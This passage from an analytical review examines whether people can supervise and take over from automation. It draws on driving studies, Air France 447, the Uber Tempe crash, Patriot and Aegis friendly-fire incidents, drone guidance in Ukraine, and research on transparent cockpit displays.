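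*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) makes the same distinction for ships, between a remote operator who decides for himself whether to take over and one who waits for a takeover request from the ship. In the studies it reviews, operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

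### Touching the controls and controlling the machine

A driver can have both hands on the wheel within three seconds and still drive badly for much longer. In *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014), drivers who resumed control needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels more than a kilometre. In *Take Over!* (Gold and colleagues, 2013), drivers who had five seconds' warning decided faster than those who had seven, but generally made worse decisions. A short takeover time can therefore be a bad sign if the driver saved time by not checking the next lane.

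Process plants make the distinction easier to see, because the log records each step. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. In one scenario the automatic control of pressure in a methanol tank fails, and the operator has to regulate the flow of nitrogen by hand. The study runs three clocks from the moment of the fault:

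- reaction time ends when the operator switches the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual;
- response time ends with the last adjustment that sets the valve correctly;
- recovery time ends when the low-pressure alarm clears.

Most driving studies report something like the time a driver takes to first act. Safety depends on how long the operator takes to regain control, since an operator who acts quickly may still turn a valve the wrong way.

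Some drivers don't take over even when the danger is in full view. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to respond to an object in its path. The object was either a stationary car or a bag made to look like rubbish, and 21 of the 76 drivers hit it although they were looking at it. Some had their hands on the wheel. They had noticed the object and had time to act, but they expected the car to deal with it. This is Endsley and Kiris's result in a setting where being slow means a collision. It is harder to dismiss than most because the drivers were in a real car and only had to brake or steer. However, the other 55 intervened, and the test track was presumably less frightening than a public road.

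### Air France 447

The loss of Air France flight 447 is the standard example of a failed takeover. On the night of 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people aboard. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable speeds. The captain had left for his rest about eight minutes earlier. The times below come from the BEA's 2012 final report.

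| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot disconnects, and the automatic thrust follows |
| 1 | The co-pilot flying says that he has the controls |
| 11 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 46 | A stall warning begins and sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
| 97 | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| About 100 | The warning stops. The aircraft is falling at some 10,000 feet per minute |
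| 263 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

On the measure that most driving studies use, the takeover took one second. The co-pilot then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed until it stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. To recover, he had to lower the nose. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, and according to the BEA the crew never understood that they had stalled. The speed reading on the left-hand display had been wrong for only 29 seconds, so the original fault had largely cleared before the continuous stall warning began. For more than half a minute after one of them said "we've lost the speeds", the crew could have kept the aircraft flying by holding a normal pitch and power setting.

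The crash supports the sceptics on how long an operator needs to understand the situation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring. The two men lost information as well as the autopilot. The aircraft had also become harder to fly, because the computers had dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. The stall warning misled them too. It stopped at very low measured speeds, when the system treated its data as invalid, and started again when the co-pilot lowered the nose. That could also have confused a pilot who had flown by hand all night.

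The BEA also looked at earlier flights on which airliners had lost their speed readings in similar conditions, and those crews had kept control. So professionals usually manage this takeover, but one crew failed completely even though it had time to spare. Research for the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, found several incident reports in which other crews had also misdiagnosed their situation and therefore responded wrongly to an automation failure.

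### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test a self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
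|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification keeps changing, and the system does not predict that she will cross |
| 2.6 | 45 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | 43 | The system recognises that a collision is likely and holds back its response for one second |
| About 1 | 42 | The operator looks up at the road |
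| 0.2 | 40 | The car begins to slow down and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator takes hold of the wheel, which switches the system off |
| 0 | 39 | Impact |

The operator put her hand on the wheel less than 0.2 seconds after the alert, but braked only 0.7 seconds after the impact. She reached the wheel faster than any average in the driving studies because she had already looked up and was reacting to what she saw. Her quick reaction made no difference, as the car travelled less than four metres in 0.2 seconds.

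Uber's engineers added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking for false alarms. The design relied on the operator to act during that second but did not signal this to her. If the car had sounded its alert at the first detection, 5.6 seconds and about 110 metres before impact, a driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would have had 56 metres left and needed 28 to stop. Anyone who took over within about 4.2 seconds could have stopped in time. But a car that sounded an alarm at every object it could not yet classify would do so often enough that its operator would soon ignore the alarms.

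The NTSB found that the operator in the Tempe crash had been looking at her phone during much of the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. Sceptics could argue that operators tend to stop paying attention on a route where the machine nearly always copes, and the NTSB did call her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. It also blamed Uber, which had too little oversight of its operators and had reduced the number in each car from two to one. Because the operator was not monitoring the car, the crash is poor evidence on whether an alert person can take over in time, but it strongly suggests that a safety case should not assume the person is alert.

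### A test that could decide it

Neither accident has a comparison group. To find out what monitoring costs, researchers would have to give the same emergency to people who had been watching and to equally skilled people who had been doing the work by hand. Each person should meet one failure that he has no reason to expect, because the second is no longer a surprise. That makes the study large. To detect a fall in successful recoveries from 80% to 60%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the difference, each group needs:

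n ≈ 7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 79

So about 160 pilots would be enough, or 160 crews if recovery is scored by crew. A laboratory with eight crews can't test that many, but a large airline puts more than 160 pilots through simulator checks every year. The test should include failures of the automation and failures of the plant or aircraft while the automation is working, since Wickens and Jamieson disagree about which kind counts. The simulator should record when the operator first looks at the relevant instrument, when they can say what is wrong, when they first act and when the system is safe again.

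The researchers should also vary T, the time available, from a few seconds to several minutes. If monitors fail more often only when T is short, Bainbridge's rule would be enough, and designers could automate the fast responses and leave the slow ones to people. The crew of Air France 447 had several minutes and still failed. If monitors also fail more often with that much time, extra time will not make up for what they lose by monitoring.

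## Whether control set up in advance holds in combat

A missile crew rarely has the several minutes that the pilots of Air France 447 had, so armed forces settle as much as they can before the fighting. They write rules of engagement, which state when a unit may fire. They program the criteria by which a weapon classifies what its radar detects, and they drill crews until they can respond with little thought. Supporters regard this as the only kind of control fast enough for missile defence. Critics answer that the rules, criteria and drills all depend on a forecast of the battle, and that a well-drilled crew will follow them even when the forecast is wrong. The US Army's use of Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 tested both views, because the enemy fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were in the air.

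### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station for its crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The system fires only if an operator authorises the shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the crews' performance, counts 11 engagements by US units during the invasion in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Nine were successful engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Fratricide, the military term for a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, made up 18% of the engagements.

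The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, viewed the same campaign more favourably. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths, and the board called the missile defence a "substantial success". It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days.

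Both verdicts can be right, because the share of engagements that hit friends depends heavily on how many enemies there are:

share = Fq / (Fq + M)

Here F is the number of friendly flights, q is the chance that a flight draws a mistaken attack, and M is the number of enemy missiles engaged. With two mistakes in 41,000 flights, q was about one in 20,500. Getting the share down from 18% to 1% against the same nine missiles would have required a q of about one in 450,000. If Iraq had fired 100 missiles instead, two mistakes would have been only 2% of engagements. (Many of the flights never came near a Patriot, so the risk for those that did was higher than q.)

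The board gave a similar explanation. It found that the system's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq.

### One minute to identify a Tornado

According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. As it began its descent, a nearby Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They queried it through Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they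 fired. According to FlightGlobal, the newly trained operators destroyed the aircraft at a range of 25 kilometres.

Several safeguards should have prevented this. The table shows what the inquiry found about each.

| Safeguard | Its condition that night |
|---|---|
| The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile | Very broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world, so a descending Tornado met them |
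| The aircraft's IFF | Faulty, probably from a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning |
| The battery's IFF codes | The encrypted mode worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used |
| The link to battalion headquarters | The communications suite was still in transit from the US, so contact went by radio through a neighbouring battery |
| Return routes for aircraft | The Tornado followed the published speed and height, but the planners had not allowed for the Patriots' positions |
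| Procedures for an aircraft with failed IFF | They existed, but the aircrew didn't know that theirs had failed |
| Rules of engagement | The crew complied with them, and they allowed firing in self-defence |

The crew could have waited, and the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They could also have asked the neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to headquarters, though it is unclear whether an answer would have arrived in time. The crew's training discouraged both options. It taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms or the weapons Iraq actually had. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they may have mattered less than the table suggests, since a complete power failure would have disabled the simpler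 mode too.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry found that those rules, set in advance, were not robust enough to stop a crew from attacking a friendly aircraft.

A supporter of prior control could fairly object that much of it was missing. The battery might well have held its fire if it had had its communications suite, a full set of codes and criteria written for Iraq. But someone had let it operate without them, under the same authority to fire in self-defence. A stricter rule could have reduced that authority whenever a battery lacked communications links. That rule would also be control set up in advance, but planners would have to foresee that their equipment might not arrive.

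### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders added a safeguard meant to give people a second look. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. The system could then track and classify a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, near Karbala, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false report to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

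On this account, the order was a mode error. The safeguard made the error possible by turning a routine preparatory step into the last human decision before launch. Hawley says the tactical director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The two reports made everyone more confident in the identification, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain why the operators had mistaken an aircraft for something much faster.

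The two accounts may describe the same order, if the summary counted "ready" as a command to launch. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley says that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. That recommendation may not have been carried out. Hawley thought it was unfair and an example of hindsight. He had read documents from the inquiries, so his explanation of the launch deserves some weight, but he published it 14 years later and the documents are classified.

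Central Command's account shows why agreement between crews can be weak evidence. The people at two batteries and a command centre shared their training and data, and they all made the same mistake. If two crews each mistook a jet for a missile once in 100 times, for unrelated reasons, both would do so only once in 10,000 times. But if the same interference or software misled them both, the second report would add almost nothing. Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that people are a safeguard against mass failure because different people make different mistakes, which is often true but was not the case here.

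After this second loss, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that permission. The change prevented further mistakes mainly by taking Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed stopping, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done.

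### Hawley's diagnosis

The general responsible for air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thought the trouble began years before that minute, with decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be little else to hit. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft also fly. Hawley's early studies for the Army indicated that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the first instructions told crews not to use it. The instructions changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when automatic mode seemed to have worked against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that the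 system misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the information did not reach the people who trained the crews.

Training made matters worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills", and Hawley adds that inexperienced people often filled key positions. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. This fits Bainbridge's account of skill loss, except that these officers were still practising every year for the war the Army expected.

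Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". He says officials were satisfied that people had "positive human control" over a weapon even if this meant little more than having someone at the console. He also found that Patriot's automatic mode left the crew few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking it over completely.

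The Tornado is the better test of his claim. According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so someone had to approve the launch. That person saw a missile symbol and no IFF reply, had a minute to decide, and had been trained to trust the symbol, so they had hardly any reason to refuse. Requiring approval in that situation makes little difference to what the system does. The claim is probably too strong for crews in general. Nobody has published how often Patriot operators rejected a wrong classification in 2003, and correct rejections would not have led to crash investigations.

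Hawley's earlier predictions make his account more credible. He had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigation told him that it had predicted everything that later happened. By 2017 the Army had increased oversight of firing decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong, but Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events went "off-script".

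In a SpaceNews article on the Defense Science Board's findings, Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation hoped the incidents would not lead the Pentagon to change its battle planning in ways that could slow future operations. He thought Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. He gave no calculation, but the nine missiles could certainly have killed many people. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, thought operators could have more say without adding much time. A spokesman for Raytheon, which makes Patriot, said the findings confirmed the system had performed as designed. Hawley himself wants a high level of automation against a large missile attack, which would overwhelm people trying to handle each shot.

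### The airliner that was climbing

Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system, combines a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Analysts often contrast it favourably with Patriot, although its best-known failure predates Patriot's. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's recollections with the ship's recorded data. The airliner was climbing along a normal commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was an F-14 fighter, and then that it was descending and speeding up as it approached. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, and the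 captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after first learning of a possible threat.

The investigators concluded that the equipment had worked as designed and that stress had probably led the crew to distort what they saw. The crew had expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit. The F-14 report probably began when an operator left his IFF equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner had moved on, and picked up a military code from another aircraft there.

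The display made this easier. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to read its altitude from a small panel and compare successive numbers. The correct data was aboard, but reading it took time and attention during a gun battle. A better judgment was possible with the information available at the time, since the captain of a nearby frigate with less advanced equipment, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

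Rogers also had reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. A rule that made captains slower to shoot might have saved the airliner, but it would also have left ships more vulnerable to attacks like the one on the Stark.

### What Aegis crews decide beforehand

Scharre, a former Pentagon official, credits the Navy's later practice with giving crews closer control of Aegis than Patriot crews had of their system. In *Army of None* (2018), he describes how a ship's officers write and test rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, for their upcoming mission. A rule might specify a speed, height, direction and distance, and how the ship should respond to anything that matches. The officers can require approval for one kind of threat and allow automatic fire against another. The crew can also use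 a physical switch to block launches.

This control is set up in advance, but by the people who will use the weapon, shortly before they need it. They have to consider what is likely to be in the area, and they can rewrite a rule when that changes. The battery that shot down the Tornado instead used criteria that someone else had written to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide.

The comparison seems to describe two ways of using automation accurately, but it is weaker as evidence that one causes fewer mistakes. Scharre relied partly on what naval officers told and showed him. A cruiser also has a larger crew, a captain aboard and its own communications, any of which could explain a good result. A doctrine rule depends on its inputs as much as Patriot's criteria did. If the rule treats the lack of a friendly IFF reply as a sign of danger, an allied aircraft with a broken IFF set can match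 the rule.

### The Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking ships with drones and missiles. Late on 21 December, Greenwich time, the cruiser fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed its target after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

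The Navy published its investigation a year later, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the findings. The cruiser had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, and so had Link 16, the data network that lets ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on watch didn't know IFF was not working. A helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble too.

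The plan had also changed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Houthis responded to American air strikes sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors. Observers aboard the cruiser then came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. When the two jets appeared as "unknown", the observers had little reason to suppose that either was friendly.

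Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a stop until almost five minutes after the first report of firing. The cruiser's two launches came within about a minute of each other, so only an almost immediate order could have protected the second jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The investigators blamed people as well as the equipment. They found that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little training with the rest of the group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on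 only seven of the previous 45 days.

The crew of the Gettysburg, an Aegis ship, made much the same mistake as the Patriot crews, which weakens the idea that Aegis has solved the problem. Defenders can reasonably reply that the crew lacked the joint practice on which the Navy's method depends, but if every failure is taken as proof of too little training, no failure could count against the method. It would help to know how other ships performed with the same faults. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected more than cruisers, that over 30 warships had taken part in sustained fighting, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. One friendly jet shot down in such a campaign may be a low rate, but the Navy has not published the number of friendly aircraft that its ships tracked without IFF.

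The same weakness had come up 20 years earlier. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises before. The Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. A force can know about a fault for years and still give crews procedures that assume the equipment works.

Friendly fire also happens without much automation. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American jets on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, to Kuwaiti air defences. All six crew members survived. But unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* blamed at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter. The cause was still under investigation when both accounts appeared. If the sources are right, the incident shows that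 replacing an automated weapon with a person at the trigger does not by itself prevent such mistakes.

### Drones that lose their operators

The war in Ukraine is testing a different kind of prior control. Operators steer small attack drones by video, but the link often fails in the last few hundred metres, because of radio jamming or because the drone has dropped behind a hill. Both sides therefore use drones that can finish the attack alone. The operator marks a target on the screen, software follows that patch of the image, and the drone keeps flying towards it after the signal disappears.

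Manufacturers sell guidance kits openly, and in July 2025 Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 of them. A person still chooses the target, seconds before the strike, but can then no longer call off the attack if a civilian appears or the software starts following the wrong vehicle.

Claims about effectiveness are harder to check. In a 2025 study of autonomous warfare in Ukraine, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that guidance by software that follows an object could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. Such figures do not measure control, because a hit on the object the software was following counts as a success even if the operator would have stopped the attack.

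Claims that drones choose their own targets in combat remain mostly unproven. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. The same month Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones in its attack on Russian bomber bases had lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of artificial intelligence and detonated at the designated target. Both statements may be true. But the first came from Russia's enemy, which had examined captured parts, and finding a capable computer does not show how the Russians used it in an attack. The second came from the service that carried out the raid, and it describes targets that people had chosen beforehand, parked on known airfields. No public investigation of these drones is as detailed as the Tornado inquiry, and the armed forces involved have not released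 flight logs that would show what happened after the drones lost their signal.

### What would settle it

Researchers could test Hawley's claim in simulators by replaying recorded radar tracks to Patriot and Aegis crews. Some tracks would match the expected attack and others would not. In some runs, an IFF set would fail without warning, a flight plan would change, or a neighbouring unit would report the same false missile. The researchers would then compare each crew's decisions with what the automatic mode would have done alone.

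The two most important figures are the share of wrong recommendations to fire that a crew rejects (a) and the share of right ones it rejects (b). If both are close to zero on the unexpected tracks, the crew is in effect part of the automation. If a is 50% and b is 5%, the crew would, on average, have saved one of the two aircraft in 2003 and let through about half a missile (0.05 × 9). In an attack with 100 missiles and the same two misidentified aircraft, it would save one aircraft and let through five missiles. A commander might sensibly want that crew in the first battle and a more automatic system in the second, but would need to know beforehand which kind of battle was coming.

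Proving that the software is safe enough takes far more data. If a system makes no mistaken attacks in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in 450,000 friendly flights, they would need about 1.35 million such flights without a mistaken attack. Armed forces could replay that many recorded flights on a computer, but a result with no mistaken attacks would cover only the conditions in the recordings.

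The armed forces already hold much of the data an outsider would need to judge whether control holds in combat, including how often operators overrule a classification, how often IFF fails in service, how many engagements crews break off, and how often tests end in a simulated attack on friendly forces. The full Defense Science Board report and the Army's inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns are classified, and the Navy blacked out many of its conclusions about the Gettysburg. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew the classification criteria could fly a missile so that it looked like an airliner. Error rates would reveal much less. An independent body with access to the secret records could publish these rates by type of system, training and conditions, and include the cases in which a crew refused to fire and was right.

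## Whether displays and training make machines easier to anticipate

After the Patriot losses of 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more awareness and control of each engagement. It also recommended training crews on confusing scenarios that include surprises. These recommendations are based on the view that operators fail to anticipate machines because of poor design and preparation, which Woods and Sarter share. Bainbridge and Endsley also want better displays and more training, but they expect part of the problem to remain because operators who mostly watch get little practice and pay less attention.

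Both sides can therefore accept that a new display helped in an experiment. They disagree about how much difficulty remains, especially in events that neither designers nor trainers foresaw. Most experiments are poor evidence of this, because the people who test a remedy usually also choose the faults it is tested on.

### A signal on the wrist

Pilots often don't notice when an autopilot changes mode by itself. *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* attributes this partly to displays that pilots can read only by looking straight at them. Sarter and her colleagues tried signals that pilots could feel, or see out of the corner of an eye, while doing something else.

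In the touch experiment, which she ran with Aaron Sklar, 21 flight instructors flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner. A third had only the usual mode labels, a third only a small vibrating device on the wrist, and a third both. The experimenters made the automation change mode without a command while the pilots did other work. That work was hardest when the pilots had to manage the automation itself.

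According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), the pilots who had only the labels noticed 83% of the changes, and the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. In one case the pilots with the device responded in about two seconds instead of five, and for most other events they were about one second faster. The advantage was greatest when the pilots were busiest. The signal did not measurably worsen their ability to follow the flight path or spot other aircraft.

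The vibration also indicated which of two mode changes had occurred, by coming on either the inner or the outer side of the wrist. Sarter reports that pilots misread only seven of 168 signals. In a companion experiment, pilots had either a more conspicuous mode label or a coloured strip along the bottom of both screens. They hardly ever confused the two kinds of change, but under heavy workload they still missed a considerable number. A follow-up found that such visual signals work less well against a moving background of similar colours, which modern cockpit displays usually have.

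Vibrating alerts have limits too. Pilots sometimes missed the vibration when the arm wearing the device was busy, and the aircraft's own vibration could mask it. An airliner has many more than two mode changes to distinguish. The pilots also knew the experiment was about mode changes, whereas someone who feels a buzz at every routine change for several years may well stop paying attention to it.

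Noticing a mode change is also only half of what the pilot has to do:

share handled = share noticed × share of those understood

Suppose pilots understand what a mode change means for the flight in 60% (an invented figure) of the cases they notice. Raising the share they notice from 83% to 99% would then raise the share they both notice and understand from 50% to 59%. At Bangalore the check pilot named the active mode aloud, so a buzz on his wrist would probably have added little.

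The signal responds to the mode change itself, so the pilot should feel it even when the change results from a combination of settings that nobody had considered. It would not help when the surprise involves no mode change, as when a captain dials in the wrong number. On the 737 MAX, it would have warned pilots of MCAS only if Boeing had chosen to connect the two.

### Showing goals, reasons and forecasts

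Researchers call a display transparent if it lets the operator see how the machine arrives at its actions. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues published a widely used scheme with three levels of transparency. The examples in the table illustrate what such a display might have shown at Bangalore.

| Level | What the display adds | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the automation is doing and aiming at | Descending with the engines at idle towards 700 feet |
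| 2 | Why | The selected altitude changed while the aircraft was levelling off |
| 3 | What will happen next, and how certain that is | On the present path, the speed will fall by about ten knots in the next ten seconds |

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested three levels of display transparency. Thirty people directed groups of unmanned vehicles, each completing eight missions at each level. For every mission, a program recommended a first and a second plan. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. People chose better when the display showed more, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

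This experiment is a better test than most because the program was wrong about something its own reasoning did not cover. But it was wrong in 37.5% of the missions, far more often than an autopilot, so participants had good reason to check it. They were also prompted to judge a recommendation, whereas someone supervising a running machine has to notice without a prompt that it is about to go wrong.

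The wider evidence moderately favours transparency. In a systematic review of 17 experiments in van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people supervised a machine or responded to its proposals. The effects varied with the task, the kind of machine and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display.

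The dissertation also includes an experiment with ships' officers, described in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues. In it, 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload. The result is more useful than one from students because the participants were professionals reading a realistic display. However, they were asked to study the display, and an officer at the end of a quiet night watch may not be looking at it.

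Skraaning and Jamieson, who had found no sign of the lumberjack effect in nuclear crews, tested transparent displays with process plant operators in *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2021). Some versions helped and others did not, which is a good reason not to treat transparency as a single quantity that designers can increase or decrease. A plant operator already has hundreds of readings to monitor, and the reasons behind an automatic action compete with them for attention.

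A drawing of the machine's planned path seems the most direct aid to anticipation, because operators can compare it with what they want without working out the machine's reasons. But the drawing can mislead them if the plan behind it is wrong. The Boeing 737-300 whose crew had not updated the stored cruising height flew straight past the descent point marked on its display. A crew that trusted the display would have been more surprised than a crew without one.

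### Faults that the machine cannot detect

Displays that explain a machine's reasoning are less useful when nobody foresaw the event, because the explanation comes from the same model of the world that has failed. A display that explained the Thule radar's warning in 1960 would have listed real echoes and a path consistent with a missile attack. It could not have shown that the echoes came from the moon, because the model did not include the moon.

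In their 2025 design rules for joint work between people and machines, Jalaeian and colleagues say designers should show how a machine's view of the world differs from reality, even when the machine can't detect the difference. For example, if mud covers a self-driving car's sensors, the car may treat a clear road as full of obstacles. The display should therefore put the machine's interpretation next to other information about the same scene, so that a person can see that they don't match.

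Another rule is that a display should let users predict, to a reasonable degree, what the automation will do next, including what inputs it is likely to receive, what it will do with them and how the automation itself may be changing over time. A companion rule is that the display should show the current mode, its goals and the conditions under which the system will leave it. The A320 at Bangalore displayed its current mode but not the conditions for leaving it.

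These rules are hard to meet, and the one about future inputs may be impossible to meet in full. To forecast what an autopilot will do in ten minutes, a display also has to forecast the wind, the traffic and the controller's next instruction. It can only show what will happen if these turn out as expected, and sceptics are worried about the cases where they don't.

A less ambitious part of the guidance may help more with unforeseen events. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend icons and pop-up messages for simple, certain conditions, and graphs that are always displayed for complex, uncertain ones. Someone has to decide in advance what will trigger a pop-up message, but a constant graph of airspeed against engine power needs no trigger. A pilot can see that the lines have moved apart before anyone knows why, provided he looks at the graph and knows what it normally looks like.

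So far only practitioners' ratings support the rules, and Jalaeian and colleagues call for evaluation in practice. A simple first step would be to score 20 existing systems on the scale the practitioners used, from one (clearly violates the rule) to five (clearly applies it), and check whether high-scoring systems have fewer reported surprises.

Zhang and colleagues, who study autonomous ships, propose software that estimates the operator's state and selects what to explain and when, to avoid overload. This could keep a transparent display readable in an emergency. But the operator would also have to anticipate the behaviour of this second automatic system, which could hide a reading the operator needs if its estimate is wrong.

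### Routine and adaptive expertise

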